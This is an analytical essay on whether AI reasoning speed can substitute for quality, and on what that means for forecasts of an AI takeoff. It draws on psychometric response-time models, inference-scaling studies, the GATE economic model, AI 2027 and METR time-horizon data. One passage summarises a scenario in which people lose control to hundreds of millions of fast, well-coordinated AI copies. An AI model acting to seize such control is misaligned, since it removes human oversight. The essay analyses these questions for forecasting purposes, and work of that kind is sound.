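Psychologists have had to separate speed from quality in people for about a century. As *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* explains, a speed test has questions so easy that the score depends on how many a person completes in the time allowed. A power test gives people enough time to attempt every question and counts correct answers. Most real tests mix the two. Some early theorists treated speed as part of intelligence. *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* describes one who held that if two people answer the same questions correctly, the quicker one is more intelligent.

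The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone (1937) drew the distinction more carefully in *Ability, motivation, and speed*. He imagined a surface showing one person's chance of solving a problem, given its difficulty and the time spent on it. He defined ability as the difficulty at which the person would have an even chance of success with infinite time. He thought motivation changes how fast someone works but not their ability. Ability in this sense is very nearly what AI researchers would now call a model's ceiling.

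Whether such a ceiling exists depends on the shape of the surface. In *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (2009), the psychometrician Wim van der Linden compares two later models that give opposite answers. Edward Roskam's, from 1987, adds the logarithm of the time spent to a person's ability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ + ln t − b))

Here t is the time spent, and p, θ and b are the chance of a right answer, ability and difficulty, as in item response theory. As t grows, p approaches 100%, so extra time can always make up for difficulty. Wang and Hanson's 2005 model instead subtracts a penalty for haste that fades away as time increases. Leaving out guessing and differences between questions in how sharply they separate people, it is:

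p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − s/t − b))

where s is larger for slower people and slower questions. With unlimited time the penalty vanishes, and p settles at a level set by ability and difficulty alone. The table compares the two for an invented test-taker and a hard question, with the numbers chosen so that both models start from the same point.

| Time spent | Roskam | Wang and Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
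| 10 | 6% | 9% |
| 100 | 40% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 12% |

The two are hard to tell apart at short times, and the second looks slightly better. Only much longer runs show which one describes the test-taker.

On a graph of a reasoning model's ability against the logarithm of time, a faster chip shifts the whole curve left, while training changes the curve's height and shape. In Roskam's model the curve is a straight line that rises forever, so shifting it left is the same as raising it. A tenfold speedup adds exactly 2.3 units of ability at every deadline, and nobody could tell from the scores whether the chip or the reasoning model had improved. In Wang and Hanson's model the curve flattens, and shifting the flat part sideways changes nothing. So speed and quality are interchangeable where a model's curve still slopes, but not where it levels off.

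Van der Linden objects to both models, partly because they treat time as speed. If one person takes 9 seconds to add two numbers and another takes 13 seconds to add four, the second may well have worked faster. Adding four numbers also takes more work than adding two, but it isn't much harder. He therefore gives every question a difficulty and a separate time intensity, the amount of work it takes.

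His own model, which van der Linden (2005) sets out in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, appeared in a journal in 2007. It gives each person an ability and a separate speed. Ability and difficulty determine the chance of a right answer, and speed and time intensity determine how long the answer takes:

expected ln(time) = time intensity − speed

A higher level of the model describes how ability and speed are related across a population. This separates two easily confused facts. A person makes more mistakes when hurrying, but across many people, the faster ones may also be more accurate. Measuring the first effect requires having the same person work at different speeds.

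A test therefore measures a person's "effective" ability at the speed they chose. De Boeck and Jeon (2019) note in *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* that if the same person concentrated more on accuracy, their measured ability would be higher and their measured speed lower. Van der Linden concludes that test scores rank people correctly by ability only if they all work at the same speed. A leaderboard that compares one model at maximum effort with another at medium effort has the same problem.

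### What the models' tests show

A language model can answer quickly because it writes tokens quickly, which depends mostly on hardware and the model's size, or because it writes few tokens, which depends on how the model behaves.

In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted a version of van der Linden's model to language models, using the length of the chain of thought in place of response time. They gave competition maths problems to more than 80 open models with two kinds of prompt, which produced 138 test-takers. More able models wrote longer chains on all four sets of problems, and the link was stronger on harder sets. "Speed" in this analysis means brevity, so the more able models counted as slower.

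That is a fact about a population of models, so van der Linden's warning applies, and it doesn't show that any particular model would improve if it wrote more. Xu and colleagues use length as extra evidence about ability, which can produce odd results. In one ranking, a model with 14 right answers and an average chain of 5,922 tokens ranked above one with 15 right answers and an average of 5,168 tokens.

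Effort settings make it possible to run the experiment van der Linden wanted, in which one test-taker works at two speeds. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B on 160 problems that involve finding the best explanation for something. The model scored 86.3% at high effort and 82.5% at low effort. On the third of the problems that people found hardest, it scored 69.2% at high effort and 53.8% at low effort, but that third has only 52 problems, so the difference is eight right answers. High effort gave no clear advantage on the easiest third.

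*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, September 2026) separates how hard a problem a model can solve from how much it writes. The study used five of the small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. The models added lists of numbers, checked whether brackets matched, determined whether a string had an odd or even number of ones, and found the item at a given position in a list. Each model attempted 100 problems at each of 12 lengths, ranging from 2 to 500 items.

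Success fell roughly exponentially as the lists grew. Apart from a floor that the curve approaches on very long lists, it follows:

chance of success ∝ e^(−n/ν)

where n is the length of the list and ν is the model's size scale. On addition, ν rose from about 26 for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest. Each doubling of the weights multiplied it by about 1.6, so reach grew more slowly than size.

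One simple explanation for the exponential shape is a constant chance of error on every number. If so, the smallest model went wrong on about 3.7% of the numbers and the largest on about 0.27%. Over a list of 364 numbers, these errors compound. If we ignore the floor, the largest model has about a 37% chance of a right answer and the smallest about one in a million. The smallest model would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of getting the list right at least once, and there would have to be a way to recognise the right answer.

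The small model could also split up the task, as the poodles do. If it added ten numbers at a time, it would get each group right about two-thirds of the time. Taking the most common answer from a few dozen attempts at each group would make errors rare, provided that the wrong answers were scattered. A modest amount of extra computation would then close a gap that had looked too large for it. This works because people already know how to split up a sum. Whoever supplies that plan is supplying part of the program, and for an unsolved problem in mathematics there may be no known plan.

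Laber and colleagues found that correct answers got longer as the list got longer, but that their length hardly changed with the size of the model. When the task was to find an item in a list, doubling the list made the answer 1.43 to 1.48 times as long for every model. The researchers suggest that a given calculation may need a certain number of steps whichever model does it, and that training doesn't usually reward brevity.

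A third explanation, at least as likely, is that all five models copied the habit of writing at length from the larger model they learned to imitate. The 70-billion model also started from a different company's base model than the other four, and the study covers only one family and four elementary tasks. Newer models can be more concise, as GPT-5.2 was on FrontierMath. But in this family, the larger models could solve harder problems without being more concise, so a single measure of how good a model is would have missed that difference.

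### The case for dropping the distinction

In AI, quality comes largely from computation. Developers use computation to set a model's weights, and AlphaGo Zero's network learned most of its judgement from its own searches. On this account, good judgement is the stored result of earlier computation, and thinking for longer uses more computation at inference time, so a faster computer provides more of both.

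The measurements give this some support. Raising a model's thinking level can move it as far up an ability scale as replacing it with a better model. High effort also helped GPT-OSS-20B most on the hardest problems. If extra time had only let it tidy up easy answers, it would have gained most on the easy ones. Where a model's performance is still rising with more thinking time, nobody can tell from its answers alone whether it is faster or better.

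But the argument about stored computation depends on letting the weights change, and Vinge and Bostrom were asking about one mind running at different speeds. If speed includes whatever a developer could build with a faster computer, then Vinge's sped-up dog also counts as a speed superintelligence, as long as someone rewires its brain along the way.

Two results would greatly strengthen the case. The first would be a fixed model whose success on hard problems kept rising, as Roskam's curve does, over budgets from thousands of tokens to billions. The second would be an old model finding a new result. Researchers could take a 2025 model, whose training ended before anyone had the 3-SAT algorithm, and give it modern memory and tools and a thousand times the 14 million tokens that Claude used. If the old model found the algorithm, it would be hard to argue that the newer one had any advantage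 except needing fewer tokens.

### The case for keeping it

Someone can accept everything that Bostrom and Deutsch say about Turing machines and still distinguish speed from quality, because nobody has unlimited time. A gap that would take 700,000 attempts to close on a sum might take 10²⁰ on a proof. A faster chip only makes the attempts come sooner, and knowing that a machine could do something in 85 billion years is little help in predicting what it will do next month.

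On hard puzzles, models can write far more and still fail. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% on the easiest puzzles to 5.7% on the hardest, and three other models from the same period ended below 1%. Meanwhile, the models' average output rose from between 4,000 and 11,000 tokens to between 20,000 and 61,000. Kimi K2 wrote the most at every level and never beat GPT-5, which wrote the least. Because output length was left to the models, the result shows that the extra tokens they wrote on the hardest puzzles were not enough, but not what a hundred times as many would have done. Newer models may also do much better on the same puzzles.

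The most convincing evidence that speed and quality are still distinct would be a set of problems that a newer model solved quickly but an older model almost never solved at any inference budget, even with the best available memory, tools and checks. It would also be evidence if, as problems got harder, ever more thinking was needed to match the same improvement in the model. Snell's study of competition maths already contains hints of this. Defenders of the distinction would have to weaken their claim whenever better software let an old model exceed its supposed ceiling, as has already happened on ARC-AGI-3.

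### Four quantities instead of two

Both sides use "quality" to mean at least two things: how much a model gains from each further step of thinking, and how far it can eventually get. If these can vary separately, replacing speed and quality with four quantities may be more useful.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What usually changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per second | Time the output | Faster chips, smaller models |
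| Number of copies | Count them | Money for more chips |
| Gain per step | Compare scores at several thinking budgets | Training |
| Ceiling | Find the difficulty at which long runs stop helping | Training, memory, tools |

Bostrom's forms of superintelligence fit this scheme fairly well. A speed superintelligence takes a great many steps per second, with a human's gain per step and ceiling, and a collective superintelligence has many copies. A quality superintelligence has a higher ceiling and probably a larger gain per step. Psychologists had a similar idea about the third quantity. *A Double Hazard Model for Mental Speed* (2000) defines "mental power" as the precision a person gains per unit of time, and treats problem-solving speed as a result of it.

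Two hypothetical models show why gain and ceiling need separate entries. Both have an ability of 0 at 1,000 tokens. Model A gains 0.5 units each time its tokens double, up to a ceiling of 2. Model B gains only 0.3 units per doubling, but its ceiling is 4.

| Tokens | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 million | 2.0 | 4.0 |

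A tester would judge A the better model at 10,000 tokens and the two models equal at 100,000. If a customer then bought a chip ten times faster, B would improve by a full unit and A would not improve at all. The four quantities predict what each customer will see, but there is no useful answer to whether B is faster or better than A.

The scheme has problems. Steps differ in size, since a token from the 70-billion-parameter model in Laber's study takes roughly 47 times as much computation as one from the smallest model. The quantities also affect one another over time, because faster chips let a developer train the next model sooner. A model's gain and ceiling vary by type of problem, so an accurate description might need dozens of numbers. None of the four quantities directly covers breadth of knowledge, which seems to have mattered in the proofs of 2026.

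The scheme would be useful if researchers could measure the four quantities at ordinary budgets and use them to predict a model's scores at untried budgets. It would be unnecessary if gain per step and ceiling always rose together, because one number for quality would then be enough. If no ceiling ever appeared, the fourth quantity would serve no purpose, and the case for dropping the distinction between speed and quality would look much stronger.

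One experiment could bear on all three positions. Researchers would give several generations of models the same hundred problems, a good way of keeping notes, and budgets from 1,000 to 100 million tokens. With one copy working on each problem, the longest runs would take about 12 days at 100 tokens a second, or about 37 hours at the 750 tokens a second of OpenAI's fast mode. Thurstone could define ability only by imagining infinite time, because no examiner can keep a person on one question for a lifetime.

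## What follows for forecasts of takeoff?

Forecasters disagree about when takeoff will begin and about its shape. In a smooth takeoff, AI moves past human ability over months or years, in steps that people can watch. In a sharp one, it does so in a jump. Many writers call the smooth kind "slow", although it may well start sooner than the sharp kind.

Long thinking could make takeoff smoother, because it can reveal some of a new model's abilities in advance and makes the strongest systems expensive to run. It could also make takeoff sharper by letting models do years of research in weeks and giving developers better training material. Some researchers expect neither effect to matter much, because experiments, computing power and institutions limit how fast progress can go.

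### Seeing the next model early

In the 2024 forum discussion about thinking time, one participant argued that giving the current model 100 times the inference compute shows what a model trained on 100 times the compute will do. If so, new abilities would first appear in a slow form that uses a lot of compute, and the next model would only reduce the compute they need.

The measured exchange rates between inference and training compute give a shorter preview. A hundred times the inference compute matches about 50 times the training compute at the rate Jones found in Hex, about 23 times at AlphaCode's rate, and ten times on tasks whose answers take little compute to check. If each GPT generation uses 100 times the training compute of the last, the preview covers 50% to 85% of the distance to the next generation on a logarithmic scale.

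It also misses any abilities beyond the current model's limits, which is where a surprise would come from. On ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35% with its reasoning switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% two months earlier. Nobody gave the older model 100 times its usual compute budget, so we can't be sure that it would have fallen short of 35%, but the newer model's lead did not depend on longer thinking.

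The participant mainly wanted the preview for safety. Developers usually first encounter a dangerous ability in a new, untested model. They could instead let an older, tested model think with 100 times the compute and ask it to design a weapon on paper. If it failed, the new model would probably fail at normal effort. Another participant asked how anyone would judge the design without building it. The preview works best where answers are easy to check, but some of the most worrying abilities are hard to check safely.

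### A million copies or ten thousand

Suppose a company has enough chips to run a million copies of a model at normal effort. If a harder kind of work needs 100 times as many tokens per task, the same chips can complete only as many of those tasks as 10,000 copies could complete at normal effort.

If each task needs a single chain of thought 100 times as long, all million copies keep running, but a task that took an hour now takes just over four days. If parallel attempts work instead, 100 copies can finish each task in an hour, and the company has 10,000 such groups. The long chain also removes most of the model's speed advantage over people. At the rough estimate of 300 times human speed, a model that needs 100 times as many tokens as a person finishes only three times as fast.

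In early 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, considered what such costs would mean in his post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. He had in mind a scenario by the writer Holden Karnofsky in which whoever trains the first human-level AI can use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. People lose control to these fast, well-coordinated copies, even if none is cleverer than a person.

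OpenAI's o3 made it look less likely that the first human-level systems could be deployed as many copies. At its highest setting, it cost about $3,000 per puzzle on an earlier ARC-AGI test. Kidd guessed that frontier models would cost about 1,000 times as much to deploy as people had expected, which would reduce the number of copies from several hundred million to several hundred thousand. He became less worried about speed and collective superintelligence from the first human-level systems, and slightly more worried about quality superintelligence.

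The high cost is a weaker barrier to a takeoff in AI research than to a takeover of the whole economy. Ten thousand expert-level copies couldn't replace a country's workforce, but they would make a very large research department. The barrier is also temporary. Kidd thought inference costs were falling about tenfold a year, and Epoch AI later estimated fivefold to tenfold. At those rates, a 1,000-fold extra cost would disappear in three to four years and a 100-fold one in two to three.

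The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied to Kidd that developers would use a model like o1 largely to produce training data for its successor, as in AlphaGo Zero's loop of search and training. A developer might sell only a cheaper model distilled from the expensive one. Outsiders would never see the intermediate models, just as Go players never saw AlphaZero a third of the way through its training.

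This weakens the argument for a smooth takeoff, because only the company would see the preview. This scenario has partly come true, since the Claude model that found the 3-SAT algorithm was an internal research version. But Gwern did not think OpenAI was close to human-level AI at the time, and he conceded that o1's kind of training might be a one-off boost.

He also doubted that long search achieves much by itself. If it did, he wrote, programmers would have solved chess in the 1960s. A computer can easily examine more positions per second than a grandmaster, but examining the right ones is hard. On this view, a developer soon has to use the results of search to build a better model, and the sharpness of takeoff depends on how quickly the developer can repeat that step.

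### Decades of research in months

The other argument for a sharp takeoff is that it begins once models can do research without getting stuck. Until then, much of their speed is wasted because they eventually need a person's help. After that, the research can run at machine speed.

Someone who expects human researchers to reach superintelligence by 2100 is counting on about 75 more years of work. At 300 times human speed, 75 years of thinking takes three months. Diminishing returns do not obviously defeat this argument, because even if the theory of 2110 is only slightly better than that of 2100, either would be a huge leap if it arrived in 2027. Adding researchers doesn't have the same effect as speeding them up, because later ideas build on earlier ones and people cannot work on all of them at once.

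But research also involves waiting for experiments and training runs. If a share w of the time goes to waiting that faster thought can't shorten, a model that thinks s times faster than a person speeds up the whole process by:

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table shows how long 75 years of human research would take at 300 times human speed and at 2,250 times human speed, the estimated speed of OpenAI's fast mode.

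| Share of time spent waiting | At 300 times human speed | At 2,250 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 12 days |
| 1% | 1 year | 9 months |
| 10% | 7.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 50% | 38 years | 38 years |

If waiting takes up a tenth of the time, the faster chip saves only about two months out of nearly eight years. More computing power could shorten the wait by running experiments side by side, and better judgement could shorten it because a researcher who chooses well needs fewer experiments. So the argument from speed depends heavily on whether thinking for longer improves a model's choice of experiments.

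### Work that is hard to check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the next question is whether the trials could be made faster.

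They take the prospect of AI automating AI research seriously but think most evaluations measure it badly, because they use tasks where success is easy to verify. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first test of agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

We should expect such a gap if models owe much of their progress to long thinking, which helps most where a machine can check the answers. By contrast, it may take months to find out whether a research proposal is any good. Takeoff could therefore be sharp in some fields and smooth in others.

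In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argued that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He regards AI as a "normal technology" whose effects spread only as fast as institutions adapt, but he made an exception for some future discontinuity, such as AI improving itself.

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even self-improvement through automated R&D would not be sufficient for superintelligence. Reed says that nobody gets good at solving problems without access to them, and that the only source of problems is slow, laborious contact with the real world. A mind that thinks a million times faster would still have to wait for patients to recover and customers to complain.

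Mathematics is a counterexample to the strongest version of this claim, since a model can generate its own problems and check the solutions inside the data centre. But the claim is more plausible for superintelligence across all fields, which is Reed's subject.

### Is the loop strong enough?

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that this loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. His reasons include sharply diminishing returns and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. He argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Logarithmic returns to compute would also lead us to expect this.

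A loop sustains itself if each improvement leads to another at least as large. On a scale where that threshold is a strength of 1, Naam's estimate for the present loop is 0.1 to 0.2. In the simplest model, at a strength of 0.2, one unit of progress leads to 0.2 more, then 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25 units, so the loop adds a quarter to progress before it fades. At a strength of 0.9, the total would be ten units, and at 1 or more it would have no limit.

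In November, evidence from inside Anthropic suggested a stronger loop. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

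In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined this with METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In the simple picture above, that corresponds to a loop strength of 0.41, which is two to four times Naam's estimate but still well short of 1.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

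The larger disagreement is about whether the acceleration will compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if it does, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. For example, if capability takes six months to double, then three, then one and a half, and so on, all the doublings fit within 12 months. If the doublings instead take six months, then nine, then thirteen and a half, progress continues but gradually slows. A single measured speedup is consistent with either series.

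Some people accept much of what the sceptics say but still expect superintelligence soon. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects it by 2030, although he has argued for a year and a half that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

Diminishing returns would also limit how far one company could pull ahead. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use a standard formula in which the part of a model's loss that training can remove shrinks as compute to the power −0.155. Under that formula, after two companies have both scaled up 10,000-fold, a tenfold lead in compute produces a loss gap only about a quarter as large as before. They expect the same convergence if inference compute stands in for training compute, but they doubt that the formula covers models trained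 on synthetic data or by reinforcement learning, the methods the loop uses.

### GATE's cap on thinking

Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) includes an explicit rule for trading thinking against training. It simulates how investment in chips and research produces AI that can do a growing share of human tasks, and how the extra output then pays for more investment. It measures computation as "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were more chips. A model's reach is:

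reach = C × ι^(1/m), with ι no greater than a fixed maximum

C is the compute of the largest training run, ι (iota) is inference compute as a multiple of the normal amount, and m is the number of tenfold increases in inference that replace one tenfold increase in training. Epoch AI puts m between about 1 and 2, which includes Jones's 1.18. In Epoch AI's example, C is 10³⁰ operations, the maximum for ι is 100 and m is 2, so long thinking lets the model match one trained with 10³¹ operations.

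Epoch AI bases the cap on the limits that Villalobos and Atkinson found for such trades. A task beyond the cap requires a larger training run, no matter how much inference compute is available.

Long thinking also reduces the number of workers that the same chips can supply. GATE counts "digital workers", meaning the computing power that does as much of a task as one person. Suppose a company's chips supply a million digital workers for a task within the model's normal reach. For an otherwise similar task at 10³¹, the edge of the extended reach, each worker needs 100 times the compute, so the same chips supply 10,000, and for a task beyond the edge they supply none.

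The extension matters more when more tasks lie just beyond the model's normal reach. GATE assumes that, past a threshold, each tenfold increase in reach automates an equal share of the tasks that remained at the threshold. As an invented example, suppose AI can do 10% of tasks at a reach of 10²⁹ and all of them at 10³⁴. Increasing reach from 10³⁰ to 10³¹ then raises the share of tasks AI can do from 28% to 46%.

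Without the cap, the same model could do every task if it had 10⁸ times the normal inference compute. But on the hardest tasks, chips that could run a million digital workers at normal inference compute could run only a hundredth of one. For most purposes, needing that much compute is equivalent to having a cap.

Extra copies eventually stop helping too, because GATE treats tasks as complements, so a shortage of one holds back the value of the others. If the supply of digital workers is unlimited, people all move to tasks AI can't do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (how easily one replaces another) is 0.5, GATE's formula limits the economy's total labour input to 1/(1 − f)² times its original level, where f is the share of tasks AI can do. The limit is 1.9 times at 28% and 3.4 times at 46%. Making digital workers faster or more numerous cannot raise this limit, but increasing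 the share of tasks they can do does.

GATE doesn't distinguish one fast chip from ten slow ones, because Epoch AI deliberately left out the difference between serial and parallel work. It therefore cannot test the argument that serial speed makes takeoff sharp. Its formula for software research, however, shows what speed could do. Leaving out an upper limit on software efficiency, the formula is:

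growth rate of software efficiency = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

In GATE, software efficiency S grows at the rate θ × I^λ × S^(−φ), where θ is a constant, I is research effort measured as money spent, λ measures the return to effort, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, so that effort is proportional to both S and the speed of thought, k. The growth rate then becomes θ × k^λ × S^(λ−φ).

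As S rises, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than φ and falls if λ is less than φ. A higher speed k raises the growth rate but doesn't change whether it rises or falls with S. With λ at 0.5, thinking ten times faster makes progress 3.2 times faster at the start, but growth that would have slowed still slows. Even so, the speedup could compress many years of progress into a short time.

### Speed, copies and research taste

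*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a takeoff month by month. In March 2027, the leading company runs 200,000 copies of its best model, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. Yet its research into better algorithms speeds up only fourfold, which Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute to bottlenecks and diminishing returns to programming. The company also keeps human staff because "research taste", the judgement of what to try next, is hard to train when feedback is slow and data is scarce.

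By September, the company has 300,000 copies of a new model, running at about 50 times human speed, and each is better at AI research than any person. Algorithmic progress is about 50 times faster than it would be without AI. The company has roughly ten times as much labour as in March, but adding programmers was already bringing diminishing returns then, so the gain comes mainly from better judgement. A shortage of computing power for experiments still limits progress.

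The group's later AI Futures Model keeps this separation. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from them. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

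If long thinking could produce research taste, these two milestones would come close together. A company with an Automated Coder could have its many spare copies think hard about every experiment. Suppose an experiment uses $100,000 of computing power, and thinking 100 times as much as usual about which experiment to run adds $1,000. The extra thinking pays for itself if it makes the experiments just over 1% more useful.

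Nobody can quickly check a choice of research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of METR's latest tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tests do not show whether 100 times the thinking would have helped. But if taste still depends mostly on training, the gap between the milestones could be long even for a company with huge numbers of fast copies.

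The group's dates have moved a good deal, mostly because of new measurements. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and the group later raised that figure to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, gave a 50% chance of reaching the Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. After METR's November report on Anthropic, all the group's forecasters expected it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

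### What a time horizon measures

Those forecasts rely partly on METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

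A time horizon gives task length in the hours a person would need. A model that finishes a 27-hour task in ten minutes gets the same score as one that takes a week, so the horizon does not measure the model's speed.

A model's time horizon is closer to a measure of quality than of speed, but a task can take a person 27 hours because it needs one very hard idea or because it has hundreds of easy steps. If a model is equally likely to fail at each hour of human work, a 27-hour horizon means that it fails about 2.5% of the time per hour, and a one-hour horizon means 50%. Much of the improvement could therefore come from making fewer mistakes, as with the larger models that could add longer lists of numbers.

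METR bases difficulty on human working time, so its measure also doesn't naturally cover tasks that no person could do. A model might become a quality superintelligence, in the looser sense, without its time horizon showing it. A model's time horizon can also grow without any change in its weights, because a higher effort setting can help it finish longer tasks.

The horizons may also overstate what models do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. He uses models' scores on a general index of capability to estimate how long a task they can complete 80% of the time. His estimate for the best models on 1 September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when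 he compares each company's internal figure with the estimate for its own model.

Naam's 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. He acknowledges objections, including that the index may not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead. If the chance of failure per hour is constant, METR's 27 hours at 50% success corresponds to about 8.7 hours at 80%, which is more than 40 times the 12 minutes at OpenAI. The gap is large enough that tasks with clear answers are probably poor stand-ins for everyday research.

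Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, see other problems, since nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They assume that the uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate, so an uplift of 2 would become 3, then 5, then 9.

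The steady trend in time horizons is too slow for a takeoff in 2027. In April, Kokotajlo's median requirement for an Automated Coder was a horizon of one year at 80% success, or about 2,000 working hours. Starting from 8.7 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach that horizon around March 2029. To reach it by the end of 2027, they would have to double their horizons about every 1.7 months. A change that large should be visible in METR's measurements by the spring of 2027.
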